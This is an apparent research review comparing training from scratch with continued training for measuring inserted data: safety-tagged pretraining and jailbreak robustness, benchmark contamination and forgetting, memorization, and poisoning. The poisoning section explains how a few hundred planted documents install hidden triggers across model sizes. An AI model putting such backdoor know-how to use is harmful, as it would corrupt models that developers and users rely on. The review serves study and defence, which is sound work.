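Among the base models, the one trained only on safe text did worst under standard decoding. Instruction tuning then brought every model down to about 6% or less, so the start time could make little difference. The differences were clearest after the fine-tuning on mathematics.

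Sam and colleagues summarize these results as showing that earlier interventions generally make models more robust. Later work has repeated this claim, including a paper by Minder and colleagues that cites the study. The claim fits most of the SafeBeam results. But under standard decoding, which resembles how most people use a model, starting at 0% was never clearly the best choice. A more accurate summary would be that some safety data during pretraining is better than none, and that a moderate delay did no harm.

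The GCG result is also an exception to the rule that introducing safety data earlier makes a model easier to steer. With SafeBeam, the models that first saw safety data at 20% or 60% of pretraining resisted the attack significantly better than the one that saw it from the start. The researchers call this surprising and don't explain it.

Introducing safety data earlier did not reduce helpfulness much. On harmless requests with standard decoding, models that saw safety data earlier complied slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused slightly more often, but their answers were more helpful. Sam and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned the meaning of the tag better, so the surviving beams were of higher quality.

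The error bands for standard decoding come from sampling each model's answers five times. The researchers describe no second pretraining run for any start time, so all of these comparisons could change if someone repeated the pretraining, and a difference between 20% and 60% could easily be noise.

### What the linear probes found

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. If the probe can distinguish two kinds of text using a weighted sum of these numbers, the model represents the difference in an accessible form, but it may not use that difference when generating text.

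Sam and colleagues trained their probes to distinguish web documents that GPT-4o-mini had rated safe from those it had rated unsafe. For each model, they trained a probe on the activations at the last token of 500 documents of each kind, then tested it on other documents. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random unsafe document above a random safe one, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect probe.

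Probes on the final layer scored highest for models trained with warning tags from the start. Without tags, starting earlier improved the score only slightly. The base models' scores ranged from about 0.785 to 0.815, so the best start time helped the probe rank at most about three more pairs in every hundred correctly, although the researchers describe the separation with early tags as much cleaner. Scores in the first and middle layers were lower, at roughly 0.6 to 0.7, and followed similar trends.

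The result for tags is also roughly what one would expect from the training method. A language model calculates each token's probability from a weighted sum of its final-layer activations. Training it to predict a tag that appears only in unsafe text therefore already pushes it to make unsafe text recognizable from such a sum, and a model that starts earlier gets more of this training. This helps explain why SafeBeam usually worked best with an early start. The tag result is weaker evidence that early safety data gives a model a deeper understanding of harm, since the rewritten text and refusals had little effect on the probes without the tags.

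### How far a late start can stand in for an early one

The attack success rates aren't printed, but their order indicates whether the share reproduced is above or below 1. Here the 60% start is the late arm, the 0% start is the from-scratch arm, and the safe-only model is the control for both. For base models under standard decoding, the share is above 1 because the late arm did better than the from-scratch arm and both did better than the control. After the fine-tuning on mathematics, it was probably below 1, because the researchers single out 0% and 20% as the good start times there. Testing only the base models would therefore have overstated the benefit of starting late. Similarly, Tice and colleagues found that late documents moved their base models most but lost more of their effect in post-training.

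Sam and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't equalize the amount of safety data across the three starting points. If it made up a constant share of the text once it began, the model that started at 60% saw only two-fifths as much of it as the one that started at 0%. When the 0% start did best, the reason could therefore be either the early start or the larger amount of safety data. A larger amount can't explain the results where a later start did best, but the long phase of safe-only text could, as could the smaller amount of harmful text that these models read.

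Giving the model that started at 60% the same total amount of safety data as the model that started at 0% would require two and a half times the concentration, which could cause other problems. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* varied both the starting point and the concentration of specialized code data. When the code data began after 105 billion tokens, a mixture with 80% code data did substantially worse on held-out code than one with 10%, but when it began earlier, the 80% mixture did better. It would be safer to reduce the concentration of safety data for the model that started at 0% to two-fifths of its original level and leave the later one unchanged.

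Even with matched doses, the study would differ considerably from a test that uses brief continued training. The model that started at 60% trained on 240 billion tokens after the change, compared with one billion in the continued-training arm of Tice and colleagues. Its learning rate also followed the schedule of a single planned run. Training one safe-only model and branching the 20% and 60% runs off it would cut the total for all four models from 2.4 trillion tokens to 1.92 trillion.

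Maini and colleagues tested one late introduction, in which a model had ordinary pretraining and saw the warning tag only afterward, during instruction tuning. After fine-tuning on mathematics, its attack success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model trained with tags from the start. They conclude that safety has to be part of pretraining because fine-tuning doesn't remove what a model has already learned.

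Compared with the 38.8% rate for ordinary pretraining, the late tag lowered the rate by about 9 points and early training lowered it by about 31, so the late tag achieved 0.29 of the early reduction. But the 8% rate after early training appears to come from the full package, which had already reached 20% without the tag. The tag and steering would then account for only about 12 of the 31 points, and the late tag reproduced about three-quarters of their effect. In proportional terms the late tag did worse, cutting the rate by 23%, compared with 58% for the early tag. A fair test would add the tag late to a model that had the rest of the package from the start.

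*Safety Pretraining* also suggests that benign fine-tuning exposes the weakness of late safety training, but this may not hold for other interventions. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) compared models that learned to write safety reflections only in post-training with models that learned them in both pretraining and post-training. Both remained robust after benign fine-tuning. They differed under adversarial fine-tuning, which quickly erased the reflections learned only in post-training.

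## Benchmark answers inserted in new models and in released checkpoints

Sam and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of dose, because models that got safety data later also got less of it. This is easier with benchmark questions, because researchers know exactly which questions they added to the training text and how many times, and can measure the effect as extra accuracy on those questions. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) trained new models with up to 1.6B parameters on text that included test questions, and also inserted test questions into the further training of released checkpoints with 1B and 7B parameters. In both designs, four repetitions could raise accuracy by 15 points or more, and further training on other text removed most or all of the gain. The two designs are a partial pair because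 they used different models, corpora and spacing of the questions.

### Seen and unseen questions

Benchmark contamination occurs when test questions, often with their answers, get into a model's training text. This usually happens by accident, when a developer collects a web page that quotes a question. A contaminated model scores higher than it would on new questions, which makes the score a less reliable measure of what the model can do.

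Bordt and colleagues mixed questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, ARC-Easy and PIQA. They kept 10,000 questions out of training and divided others into groups, which they inserted 4, 12, 32 or 144 times. (The description of the method gives 36 in place of 32.) Each question appeared with its correct answer, at a random position among educational web pages. Because every group had the same mixture of benchmarks, the effect is a difference within one model:

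effect = accuracy on inserted questions − accuracy on held-out questions

A single run therefore contains its own control and tests four doses at once.

This only works if the held-out questions aren't near-copies of the inserted ones. PIQA, for example, has two questions about how to close a cabinet, one with the answer "push the door shut" and the other with "shut the door". The researchers removed such matches with a fuzzy text comparison, and for one benchmark they had to drop almost 30,000 of 33,410 questions. They then checked the result by training one heavily contaminated model and one clean model. The contaminated model got more than 97% of its inserted questions right, but on the held-out questions it scored 42.2% and the clean model 41.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

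Two earlier studies show why unseen questions matter. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models*, trained 124M-parameter models from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens of the Pile, following the recipe of the 2023 feedback study. Adding the test items and answers of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, raised the score from 9.1 to 11.5. Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024), in *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, continued training the released GPT-2 Large on test items from SQuAD and other benchmarks, then fine-tuned it on each benchmark's training items. They also trained control models on the same number of similar items that weren't in the test, and these often did about as well.

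A model can thus gain from practicing a type of task as well as from seeing the answers. Jiang and colleagues compared their contaminated models with models that had no such practice, so the gain they measured may include both effects. The two studies' results may differ because the studies used different controls, rather than because contamination matters more in from-scratch training.

### Model size, repetition and training length

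The table shows how much higher accuracy was on inserted questions than on held-out ones in Bordt and colleagues' new models. Each model trained for one Chinchilla multiple, with the inserted questions spread evenly through the run.

| Model | Held-out accuracy | 4 repeats | 12 repeats | 32 repeats | 144 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124M | 42.2% | +5.9 | +14.7 | +38.5 | +54.2 |
| 350M | 44.7% | +11.0 | +25.2 | +44.5 | +50.8 |
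| 774M | 49.2% | +15.6 | +32.1 | +43.8 | +46.9 |
| 1.6B | 52.1% | +15.6 | +30.3 | +39.8 | +43.3 |

More repetition widened the gap in every model. With 4 or 12 repeats, the two larger models gained much more than the smallest. With 144 repeats, the smallest gained the most, but only because every model answered about 95% or 96% of the inserted questions correctly and the larger models started from a higher baseline.

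Inserting 10,000 questions once into the 774M model's training text would add about half a million tokens to 15.5 billion, or only 0.003%. Based on the effect of four repeats on this model, the researchers suggest that a single exposure could add as much as 3 points.

In the table, larger models also trained on more text, which partly hides the effect of size. When every model trained on 7 billion tokens, four repeats produced a gap of 5 points at 124M parameters and 20 points at 1.6B.

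Longer training had the opposite effect, reducing the gap overall. With 12 repeats, the gap in 124M models was 14.7 points after one multiple of training, 18 points after two, and too small to distinguish from zero after 15.

However, spreading the same number of questions over a longer run makes them a smaller part of the text and puts more training after the average question. The researchers needed a different experiment to see how much the later training matters.

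### Forgetting in a new model

Bordt and colleagues trained another 124M model for 15 multiples of about 2.5 billion tokens each, inserting all the questions between the end of the first multiple and the end of the second. The difference in loss between inserted and held-out questions peaked at the end of this window and then shrank. After one further multiple, the model still did better on all groups of inserted questions, even those repeated only four times. After five further multiples, it did no better on any of them, including those it had seen 144 times. They call this lack of any remaining difference in accuracy complete forgetting, and attribute part of it to the optimizer's settings.

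Forgetting also depended on the data used in later training. When that training repeated the same 100 million tokens, the difference in loss levelled off above zero. A continued-training study that repeats a small corpus could therefore make contamination look more lasting than it would be in ordinary pretraining.

The spacing of the repeats also mattered. In the runs with questions spread across training, the gap was smallest for questions that happened to fall early, as expected. The largest gap was for questions whose repeats were spread evenly, not for those that fell near the end. This complicates comparisons between the designs, because a short continuation has to pack its repeats close together, and four repeats in a few thousand steps may not have the same effect as four repeats over a whole run.

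Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found a similar pattern on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that require written solutions. They trained models of 34M to 344M parameters from scratch with up to 3,162 copies of the test set. At the baseline amount of training text, models that saw 10 copies or fewer scored close to clean models, which saw none, and scores rose sharply at around 100 copies. Rewording the problems or changing their numbers removed the gain, so the models had memorized solutions without learning to solve the problems. With the number of copies fixed and up to 16 times as much training text, clean models got better at predicting the solutions, while heavily contaminated models got worse.

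The researchers also found that a single copy of the test set did not improve accuracy but did lower the loss on the solutions. In almost every model, that loss fell below the limit their scaling law predicts for clean training with unlimited computation. A model whose accuracy has returned to normal may therefore still have retained something from the inserted text.

### The released OLMo checkpoints

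To test continued training, Bordt and colleagues took intermediate checkpoints of two earlier models from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo-1B at step 369,000 and OLMo-7B at step 300,000. They inserted each question from four benchmarks four times, then resumed training on OLMo's own data.

| | OLMo-1B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain right after insertion | 15 points | 17 points |
| Further training | About 3,500 steps | 25,000 steps |
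| Portion of the gain lost | 96% | 87% |
| Gain left | About 0.6 points | About 2.2 points |

By the end, OLMo-7B's scores on WinoGrande and ARC-Easy were no longer distinguishable from the clean scores. On HellaSwag and PIQA, about 2 points of the gain remained.

This arm has no unseen questions, because the researchers inserted whole benchmarks. They compared the contaminated model with the clean one instead, but their main figure uses the clean model's accuracy from just before the insertion, not after the same amount of further training on clean data. If ordinary training raised OLMo-7B's accuracy slightly over those 25,000 steps, the contaminated model retained even less of its gain than the table suggests. Without unseen questions, the researchers also can't rule out that part of the 15 or 17 points came from practice with the question format.

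The run used less compute than pretraining a 7B model, but it took six weeks on four H100 GPUs, or about 4,000 GPU hours. Nearly all of that time was spent on training after the insertion. A group that stopped and measured the effect immediately after the insertion would have avoided most of this compute, but would have reported a gain almost eight times as large.

### Why 5.9 steps for one

OLMo-7B forgot much more slowly than OLMo-1B when measured in steps or tokens. Bordt and colleagues found that the two curves nearly coincide after a simple adjustment. If g(n) is the gain that remains after n further tokens, then

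g₇B(5.9 × n) ≈ g₁B(n)

The factor is the ratio of the models' sizes, 6.89 billion parameters to 1.18 billion. If the smaller model loses half its gain over a billion tokens, the larger one should need about 5.9 billion to lose half of its own. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on further tokens per parameter, which Chinchilla multiples also measure.

If this held generally, a researcher could measure forgetting in a small model and predict how long it takes in a large one. The researchers took the factor from the parameter counts instead of fitting it to the curves, which makes the match more impressive. But the comparison involves only two models, and they differ in more than size. Both had seen about the same number of tokens before the insertion, so OLMo-1B had seen about 5.9 times as many per parameter. OLMo-7B may have forgotten more slowly because it is larger, because it was at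 an earlier stage of training for its size, or both. The match is also inexact. After the adjustment, OLMo-7B's 25,000 steps correspond to about 4,200 steps of OLMo-1B, yet OLMo-7B kept 13% of its gain while OLMo-1B had only 4% left after 3,500 steps.

### An earlier test with BERT

Magar and Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, had already used both designs, although not to compare them. They worked with BERT, a model that learns by filling in hidden words, and SST-5, a set of short texts with one of five sentiment labels. In their from-scratch runs, they mixed labelled SST-5 examples into Wikipedia text. They then fine-tuned each model on the labelled training examples, as was usual at the time, and distinguished two effects:

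- **Memorization** is the difference between seen and unseen test examples in how often the model fills in the correct label before fine-tuning.
- **Exploitation** is the difference in accuracy on the task after fine-tuning.

With 200 copies of the data, memorization reached 60 points and exploitation almost 40. But memorization didn't guarantee exploitation, since a model trained on 600 million tokens of Wikipedia showed 15 points of memorization and less than one of exploitation.

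The researchers also varied when the examples appeared. Contamination in the first third of training led to as much as 17 points of exploitation, while contamination in the last third led to none, even though the models still memorized many labels. The learning rate fell throughout training, so late examples changed the weights less. When the researchers held the rate constant, late contamination had more effect on both exploitation and memorization. The learning rate therefore explains some of the apparent effect of timing, and continued training that raises the rate again could make late text look more influential than it would be at the end of a planned run.

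Kocyigit and colleagues cite this study for the claim that models are more susceptible to contamination late in training. But in the study, exploitation was lower for examples seen late in training, and memorization was highest for those seen in the middle.

For their continued runs, Magar and Schwartz trained the released BERT weights further on Wikipedia mixed with SST-5. They wanted to know whether it matters how many copies of the SST-5 data are in the corpus or how many times the model sees them.

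| Copies in the corpus | Passes through the corpus | Times seen | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 6.9 points |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 7.7 points |

The number of times seen mattered most. Both designs agree that exploitation exists and that it grows with exposure.

The sizes of the two effects are harder to compare. With 100 copies and little Wikipedia text, from-scratch BERT-base models showed 2 to 6 points of exploitation across three datasets. The continued models reached 7 or 8 points with half as many exposures. This suggests that continued training overstates the effect, but the released BERT was also a much better model. After fine-tuning, it got about 45% of unseen SST-5 examples right, against 34% for the model trained from scratch on 60 million tokens. The researchers plot from-scratch results at lower doses but don't give the numbers, so one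 can't calculate the ratio of the two effects at the same dose.

### Translation tests in branched runs

Kocyigit and colleagues studied contamination at a larger scale, with 1B and 8B models trained on 325 billion tokens. They branched the contaminated runs off a clean one, which cut the training they needed by more than half. They inserted text from the 2023 edition of WMT, an annual translation competition, and used the 2024 edition to check for real improvement. They scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

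The table shows how much the 8B model improved at translating English into German when the test pairs appeared 90% of the way through training.

| Copies | Gain on the inserted 2023 test | Gain on the 2024 test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.4 | +1.1 |
| 10 | +9.7 | +1.9 |
| 100 | +16.6 | +2.1 |

The model learned a little about translation from the extra examples, since its score on the newer test also rose. But increasing the copies from 10 to 100 added 7 points on the inserted test and almost nothing on the newer one.

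The timing of the insertion affected both the immediate and the final scores. When 100 copies were inserted 30% of the way through training, the 8B model's German-to-English score rose to about 70, then fell to about 40 after another 100,000 steps. The clean model finished at 33.6. Insertion at 90% caused a smaller spike but left a higher final score of 47.6. Spreading the copies between 30% and 90% usually had the largest final effect, which fits Bordt and colleagues' finding that the effect of spaced repeats lasts longest.

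These results lead Kocyigit and colleagues to question whether experiments that add contamination in extended pretraining exaggerate its real impact. Their data support this worry if the real contamination was clustered early in training. If it was spread throughout, which they consider more realistic, a late insertion usually understates the final effect and would overstate it only if researchers measured it during the spike.

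As a timing-only comparison with no full from-scratch twin, the study can't settle how continued training compares with training from scratch.

### When post-training brings the effect back

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), Kocyigit and Yildirim continued training four released base models of up to 4B parameters on 25 billion tokens. They put five copies of the test questions from GSM8K (mathematics) and MBPP (programming) into the first 2 billion tokens. They also trained a copy of each model on the same mixture without the questions, a control that the OLMo experiment lacked.

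As in the other studies, performance jumped when the model was trained on the questions, then fell back towards the clean level. The gap was close to zero by the end of the 25 billion tokens. If the experiment had ended there, five copies would have seemed to do no lasting harm.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then gave the contaminated and clean models the same post-training, using practice questions that didn't include the test items. The gap reopened to more than 2 points in nearly every case and reached 4 in the smallest model. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the tests they had seen. After reinforcement learning, they also did somewhat better on related tests they hadn't seen. The researchers suspect that the inserted questions were useful training material, partly because they had exactly the same format as the evaluation prompts.

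These gaps are small for the number of questions. GSM8K has about 1,300 test questions, and by the researchers' formula, the 95% margin for a difference between two models is almost 4 points when both get about half of them right. The true margin is probably narrower, because the formula treats the two scores as independent even though both models answer the same questions. The gap also widened in the same direction across several models and two subjects. But each condition had only one training run, so the effect's return is only likely, and its size is still uncertain.

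The developers of Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 haven't published their pretraining data, so the starting checkpoints may already have been trained on some of the questions. The inserted copies would then add less new information, and the measured gap would be smaller.

This study also has no matching from-scratch run. The researchers say they would have preferred full pretraining runs but couldn't afford them, and chose a long continuation to avoid overstating the effect. The nearest from-scratch evidence comes from Schaeffer and colleagues, who fine-tuned their contaminated models on the MATH training set. With fewer than 10 copies of the test set in pretraining, fine-tuning lowered the loss on the test solutions. At 10 copies it made no difference, and above that it raised the loss, because the models forgot solutions they had memorized.

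Schaeffer and colleagues contrast this with an earlier version of Kocyigit and Yildirim's work, which reported that fine-tuning improved test performance, and they point to the difference in design. The difference in dose could explain the contrast just as well, because five copies is within the range where fine-tuning also helped the from-scratch models. The studies also measured different things, since a fall in a contaminated model's loss doesn't show whether its lead over a clean model grew. The from-scratch result therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the finding that post-training reopens the gap.

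### How long training continues after the insertion

Chinchilla multiples can put these forgetting curves on a common scale. The OLMo figures assume about 4 million tokens per step for both models.

| Model | Times inserted | Training since insertion | Gain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| New 124M model | 4 to 144 | 1 multiple | Still measurable at every dose |
| New 124M model | 4 to 144 | 5 multiples | None measurable |
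| OLMo-1B | 4 | About 0.6 multiples | 4% |
| OLMo-7B | 4 | About 0.8 multiples | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5 | About 0.8 multiples | Close to none before post-training |
| 8B translation model | 100 | About 1.3 multiples | Less than a fifth |

The released checkpoints seemed to forget faster than the new model. After a full multiple of further training, the new model still did better on questions it had seen four times, while OLMo-1B had lost almost all of its gain after 0.6 of a multiple. But the new model had trained for two multiples when the insertion ended, compared with about nine for OLMo-7B and more than sixty for OLMo-1B. These differences, or the learning rate at the time, could explain the faster forgetting.

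The time of measurement can determine the answer to the main question. Suppose the from-scratch reference is the 1.6B model that trained for one multiple and gained 15.6 points from four repeats.

| Continued model | Share reproduced right after insertion | Share reproduced at the end |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| OLMo-7B | 1.09 | 0.14 |

The same experiment could be used to argue that continued training reproduces the whole effect or almost none of it. Neither is a fair estimate, because the from-scratch and continued-training arms also use different benchmarks and controls.

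A fairer comparison would match the amount of training that follows the inserted text. If questions appear at random positions in a run of T tokens, an average of T/2 tokens follows each one. Training a continued model for another T/2 tokens would match that average, but it would take half the compute of a full run and remove most of the reason for using a checkpoint.

The forgetting curve offers a cheaper approximation. If g(a) is the gain left after a further tokens, the expected effect of an insertion at a random point in the run is roughly

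(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ g(a) da

If OLMo-1B's gain fell in a straight line from 15 points to 0.6 over 0.6 multiples and then stayed there, the average over a run of seven multiples would be about 1.2 points. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured a gap of about one point after four repeats in a 1.5B model trained for that long. The agreement may be partly luck, because the formula ignores changes in the learning rate and treats four spaced repeats as if they came together. But it suggests that researchers can learn something useful about a long run from a short continuation if they measure the effect several times as it fades.

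## Planted passages and triggers in memorization and poisoning studies

Besides test questions, researchers have planted book passages, invented biographies and hidden triggers in training data. Three such projects help to compare training from scratch with continued training. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) confined planted text to one part of training at a time and found that a model didn't retain what it had seen only in the first quarter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted triggers in the training data of new models and of a half-trained one. Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into a single from-scratch run and used short continued runs to check whether the experiments would interfere with each other. None of the three projects fully compares the two methods, but for one of the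 ten experiments, a short continued run reproduced about three-quarters of the from-scratch effect with roughly 1% of the data.

### The same text in different quarters of training

Hubble is a suite of open models for studying memorization. Its standard models train on ordinary web text, and its "perturbed" models train on the same text plus planted documents, including passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, court cases, chat logs and test questions. Wei and colleagues randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (smaller datasets use fewer levels). They removed 7,540 web documents that overlapped with the planted ones to keep the counts accurate. Counting repeats, the planted text totals 79.9 million tokens, or 0.08% of a 100-billion-token run.

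Each perturbed model has two controls: the items it never saw and the matching standard model. The standard model proved necessary for one test, which asks models to interpret sentences with missing words. Many of the test's items share a first sentence, and random assignment put some of these related items into different groups. The perturbed models got more than half of the supposedly unseen items right, while the standard models got almost none.

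For the timing experiment, the researchers trained six 1B-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. Four had the planted text inserted during only one quarter of training, and two during only one half. The paper implies, but doesn't state, that every model received the full 79.9 million planted tokens. It describes inserting "all perturbations" in the last quarter, and it tracks items repeated 256 times in all four single-quarter runs.

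If the dose was equal, this is the cleanest separation of timing from dose of any study covered so far, because the four quarter runs then have the same items, number of repeats and concentration. They still differ in the learning rate used on the planted text and in how much training follows it. The learning rates below come from applying the cosine formula to the published settings.

| Planted text in | Training afterwards | Chinchilla multiples afterwards | Learning rate during the window |
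|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 75 billion tokens | About 3 | Peaks at 0.0004, ends at 0.00036 |
| Second quarter | 50 billion | About 2 | 0.00036 to 0.00023 |
| Third quarter | 25 billion | About 1 | 0.00023 to 0.0001 |
| Last quarter | None | 0 | 0.0001 to 0.00004 |

Wei and colleagues plot the memorization scores for each window but don't give the exact values. They report that the model that saw the planted text only in the first quarter of training had not memorized it by the end, while the model that saw it only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model that saw the same text spread over the whole run. In all four runs that confined the text to one quarter, memorization of the most repeated items rose during that quarter, peaked at its end and then declined.

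The text inserted in the last quarter of training had the strongest effect, even though the learning rate was then at most about a quarter of its peak. So even without a learning-rate restart, inserting text late can overstate the effect it would have if spread through training. In Magar and Schwartz's BERT experiments, by contrast, the low learning rate at the end of training seemed to weaken the effect of late examples.

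The result also seems to conflict with the translation study by Kocyigit and colleagues, in which spreading copies out usually had a larger final effect than inserting them late. The two results may differ because the advantage of late text shrinks quickly once ordinary training resumes. In the translation study, a tenth of training came after the late insertion, whereas the last-quarter window in Hubble runs until the final measurement.

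Whether a model counts as having memorized a passage also depends on the test. In an 8B Hubble model, Wikipedia passages repeated four times had measurably lower loss, but the model reproduced passages word for word noticeably more often only when they were repeated 16 times. The researchers describe all their tests as lower bounds, so the first-quarter model may have retained traces that the tests didn't detect.

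Larger models may also forget less. On passages from little-read books, a simple loss-based test separated seen from unseen text about as well for an 8B model trained on 16 copies as for a 1B model trained on 64. Wei and colleagues use their timing runs to recommend putting sensitive data early in training, but those runs include only 1B models, so they don't show whether this would work as well at 8B.

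All six timing runs were trained from scratch, so they compare only the effect of timing. Adding a continued-training arm would take fairly little compute. A researcher could take the finished standard 1B model, raise its learning rate again and train it for another 25 billion tokens with the same planted text. A full 1B run took about 1,130 GPU hours, so this should take about 280, plus another 280 for a control continued on clean data. Comparing the result with the last-quarter model would show how much the restart adds, and comparing it with the evenly spread model would show what share of the from-scratch effect continued training reproduces.

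### Triggers in new and half-trained models

Poisoning means planting documents in the training data so that a model learns a behaviour its developers don't want. If the behaviour appears only when the prompt contains a particular phrase, called a trigger, ordinary testing is likely to miss it. Souly and colleagues tested whether larger models need more poisoned documents.

They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text. Scattered through the data were 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice that amount of text. They used three random seeds for every condition, for a total of 72 models, which gives a much better estimate of chance variation than the single runs in most of the studies above.

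At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to succeed and 100 were not. The researchers measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of the model's output. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably broken text, and the successful attacks ended with increases of more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the 600M model and 0.00016% for the 13B model, a drop in concentration by a factor of about 20 that did not weaken the attack.

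For triggers, the number of planted documents is a better measure of dose than their concentration. A short continued-training run that matches only the concentration may therefore contain too few of these documents to have any effect.

This may not be true of other planted text. The same planted items had less effect on Hubble's 8B models in nearly all tests when the corpus had 500 billion tokens rather than 100 billion. The difference may be because the poisoned documents all teach a single behaviour that ordinary text never contradicts, or because 250 repetitions are enough that dilution no longer matters much. Even in the larger Hubble corpus, the loss-based test separated passages repeated 256 times from unseen ones almost perfectly.

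Souly and colleagues also resumed training from a public checkpoint of EleutherAI's Pythia 6.9B, taken about halfway through its original run. They did this mainly to save money, but also to see whether resumed training approximates training from scratch. In these experiments, the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the proportion of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5% over 300 steps, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The model needed more poisoned samples when many of them were in the same batch. A short continuation may have to use more poisoned samples per batch than a full run would, so its results could overstate how many a full run requires.

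Success therefore depended on the same thing in both arms, and fine-tuning experiments with Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo showed the same pattern. But the two arms differ in target behaviour, measure of success and model family, so they form only a partial pair, and it would be meaningless to calculate the share of one arm's effect that the other reproduced. The resumed runs also kept Pythia's optimizer state and original training procedure, so they are closer to a branch of the original run than to continued training from a finished model.

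After the attack's success rate had reached nearly 100%, Souly and colleagues trained the Pythia model on clean data for at least another 1,700 steps. The success rate fell slowly, and how fast it fell depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned samples. With one mixture, it fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. Because they had only three mixtures to compare, they declined to draw conclusions about the cause.

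The clean phase was also short compared with the training a half-finished model has left. It lasted 1,700 steps, or about 0.03 Chinchilla multiples, which is around 2% of the roughly 72,000 steps in the second half of Pythia's run. Benchmark answers took from half a Chinchilla multiple to several to be forgotten. The experiment shows that triggers fade under clean training, but gives little indication of how much of the effect would remain at the end of a normal run.

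### Ten experiments in one training run

Training from scratch takes much less compute per result when several experiments share one run. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a 1.5B-parameter OLMo 2 model on 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla-optimal amount, and replaced 1.8% of the text with material from ten experiments. Training took 15 days on eight H100 GPUs, or roughly 2,900 GPU hours.

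The Allen Institute for AI had already trained an ordinary version of this model, so the researchers used the same initial weights, data order and learning-rate schedule. For the control, they took the ordinary model's checkpoint at step 90,000 and lowered its learning rate to zero over 10,000 more steps, as they did for their own model. This gave them a matched clean control for about a tenth of the compute of a second run.

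Five of the ten experiments repeated earlier work, and all five reproduced the main findings:

- **Benchmark answers.** Test questions repeated four times raised accuracy by about 1 point, and those repeated 144 times raised it by 19. These gains are smaller than in the original forgetting study.
- **Triggers.** Two kinds of trigger caused the intended misbehaviour, and the model behaved much like the control when the trigger was absent.
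- **Canaries.** These are strings planted to measure how much a model reveals about its training data. Rare tokens were the easiest to detect afterwards, followed by tokens that the model found unlikely, then random ones.
- **Single batches.** The loss on an inserted batch dropped sharply, reached its lowest point about 25 steps later, and then drifted back to the level of a model that had never seen the batch.
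- **Removed passages.** The researchers took 1,000 passages that the ordinary model had memorized and removed every exact copy from the training data. The new model still completed 74.4% of them word for word. Many were software licences and other standard text that exists in countless near-identical versions.

The original canary study, by Panda and colleagues, used fine-tuning. The three types of canary ranked in the same order in a short run on an existing model as in a full run from scratch, although the chat data and other details differed.

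Bordt and Pawelczyk also repeated the forgetting study's test of inserting questions only in the second multiple of training. Five multiples later, their model still did significantly better on questions it had seen 144 times. It also did better on those it had seen four times, but not on the groups in between. They suspect the four-repeat questions were easier for the model. The same could be true of the 144-repeat questions, so it is uncertain whether any of the effect lasted.

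In one of the new experiments, the researchers wanted the model to learn facts from four fictional texts. An algorithm adjusted the number of paraphrases in the data every 1,000 steps to keep the model's knowledge on a planned path. Preliminary continued training runs helped the researchers choose the path's endpoint, an average probability of 0.08 for the correct answers. The full run ended at 0.05, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. These short runs were good enough to choose a workable target, but the researchers don't report what accuracy they had expected from it.

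### Using short runs to look for interactions

Ten experiments can share a model only if they don't affect each other's results. If one experiment adds arithmetic problems and another adds benchmark questions, the arithmetic might improve the benchmark scores too. Formally, the experiments are independent if

Y_i(only i) has the same distribution as Y_i(i and any others)

where Y_i is the outcome of experiment i, such as an accuracy. Checking this completely for ten experiments would require training a model with each of the 1,024 possible combinations. Bordt and Pawelczyk instead propose continual pretraining dependence testing, which uses short continued runs:

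1. Take a checkpoint from partway through an ordinary run. They used the ordinary model after 210 billion tokens.
2. Train it for 100 more steps, with data from one experiment replacing about 1% of the text.
3. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, including those whose data the model has not just seen.
4. Go back to the checkpoint and repeat the process for every other experiment, then once more with all of the data together.
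5. Put the changes into a matrix, with a row for each run and a column for each outcome.

The entry in row j and column i is Y_i(trained on j) − Y_i(no experiment). Entries on the diagonal show each experiment's effect on its own outcome. A large entry elsewhere means that one experiment's data change another's outcome, so a joint run would mix the two effects. The bottom row shows the effects when all the data are present, and should match the diagonal if the experiments are independent.

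Scores also fluctuate during ordinary training. To estimate by how much, the researchers trained the checkpoint for 2,000 steps without any experiment and measured all outcomes every 100 steps. They counted a change as significant only if it exceeded this variation.

They first tried the method on ten benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. Many other benchmarks also affected each other, and scores in the bottom row averaged higher than those on the diagonal. So the method can detect interactions between benchmarks.

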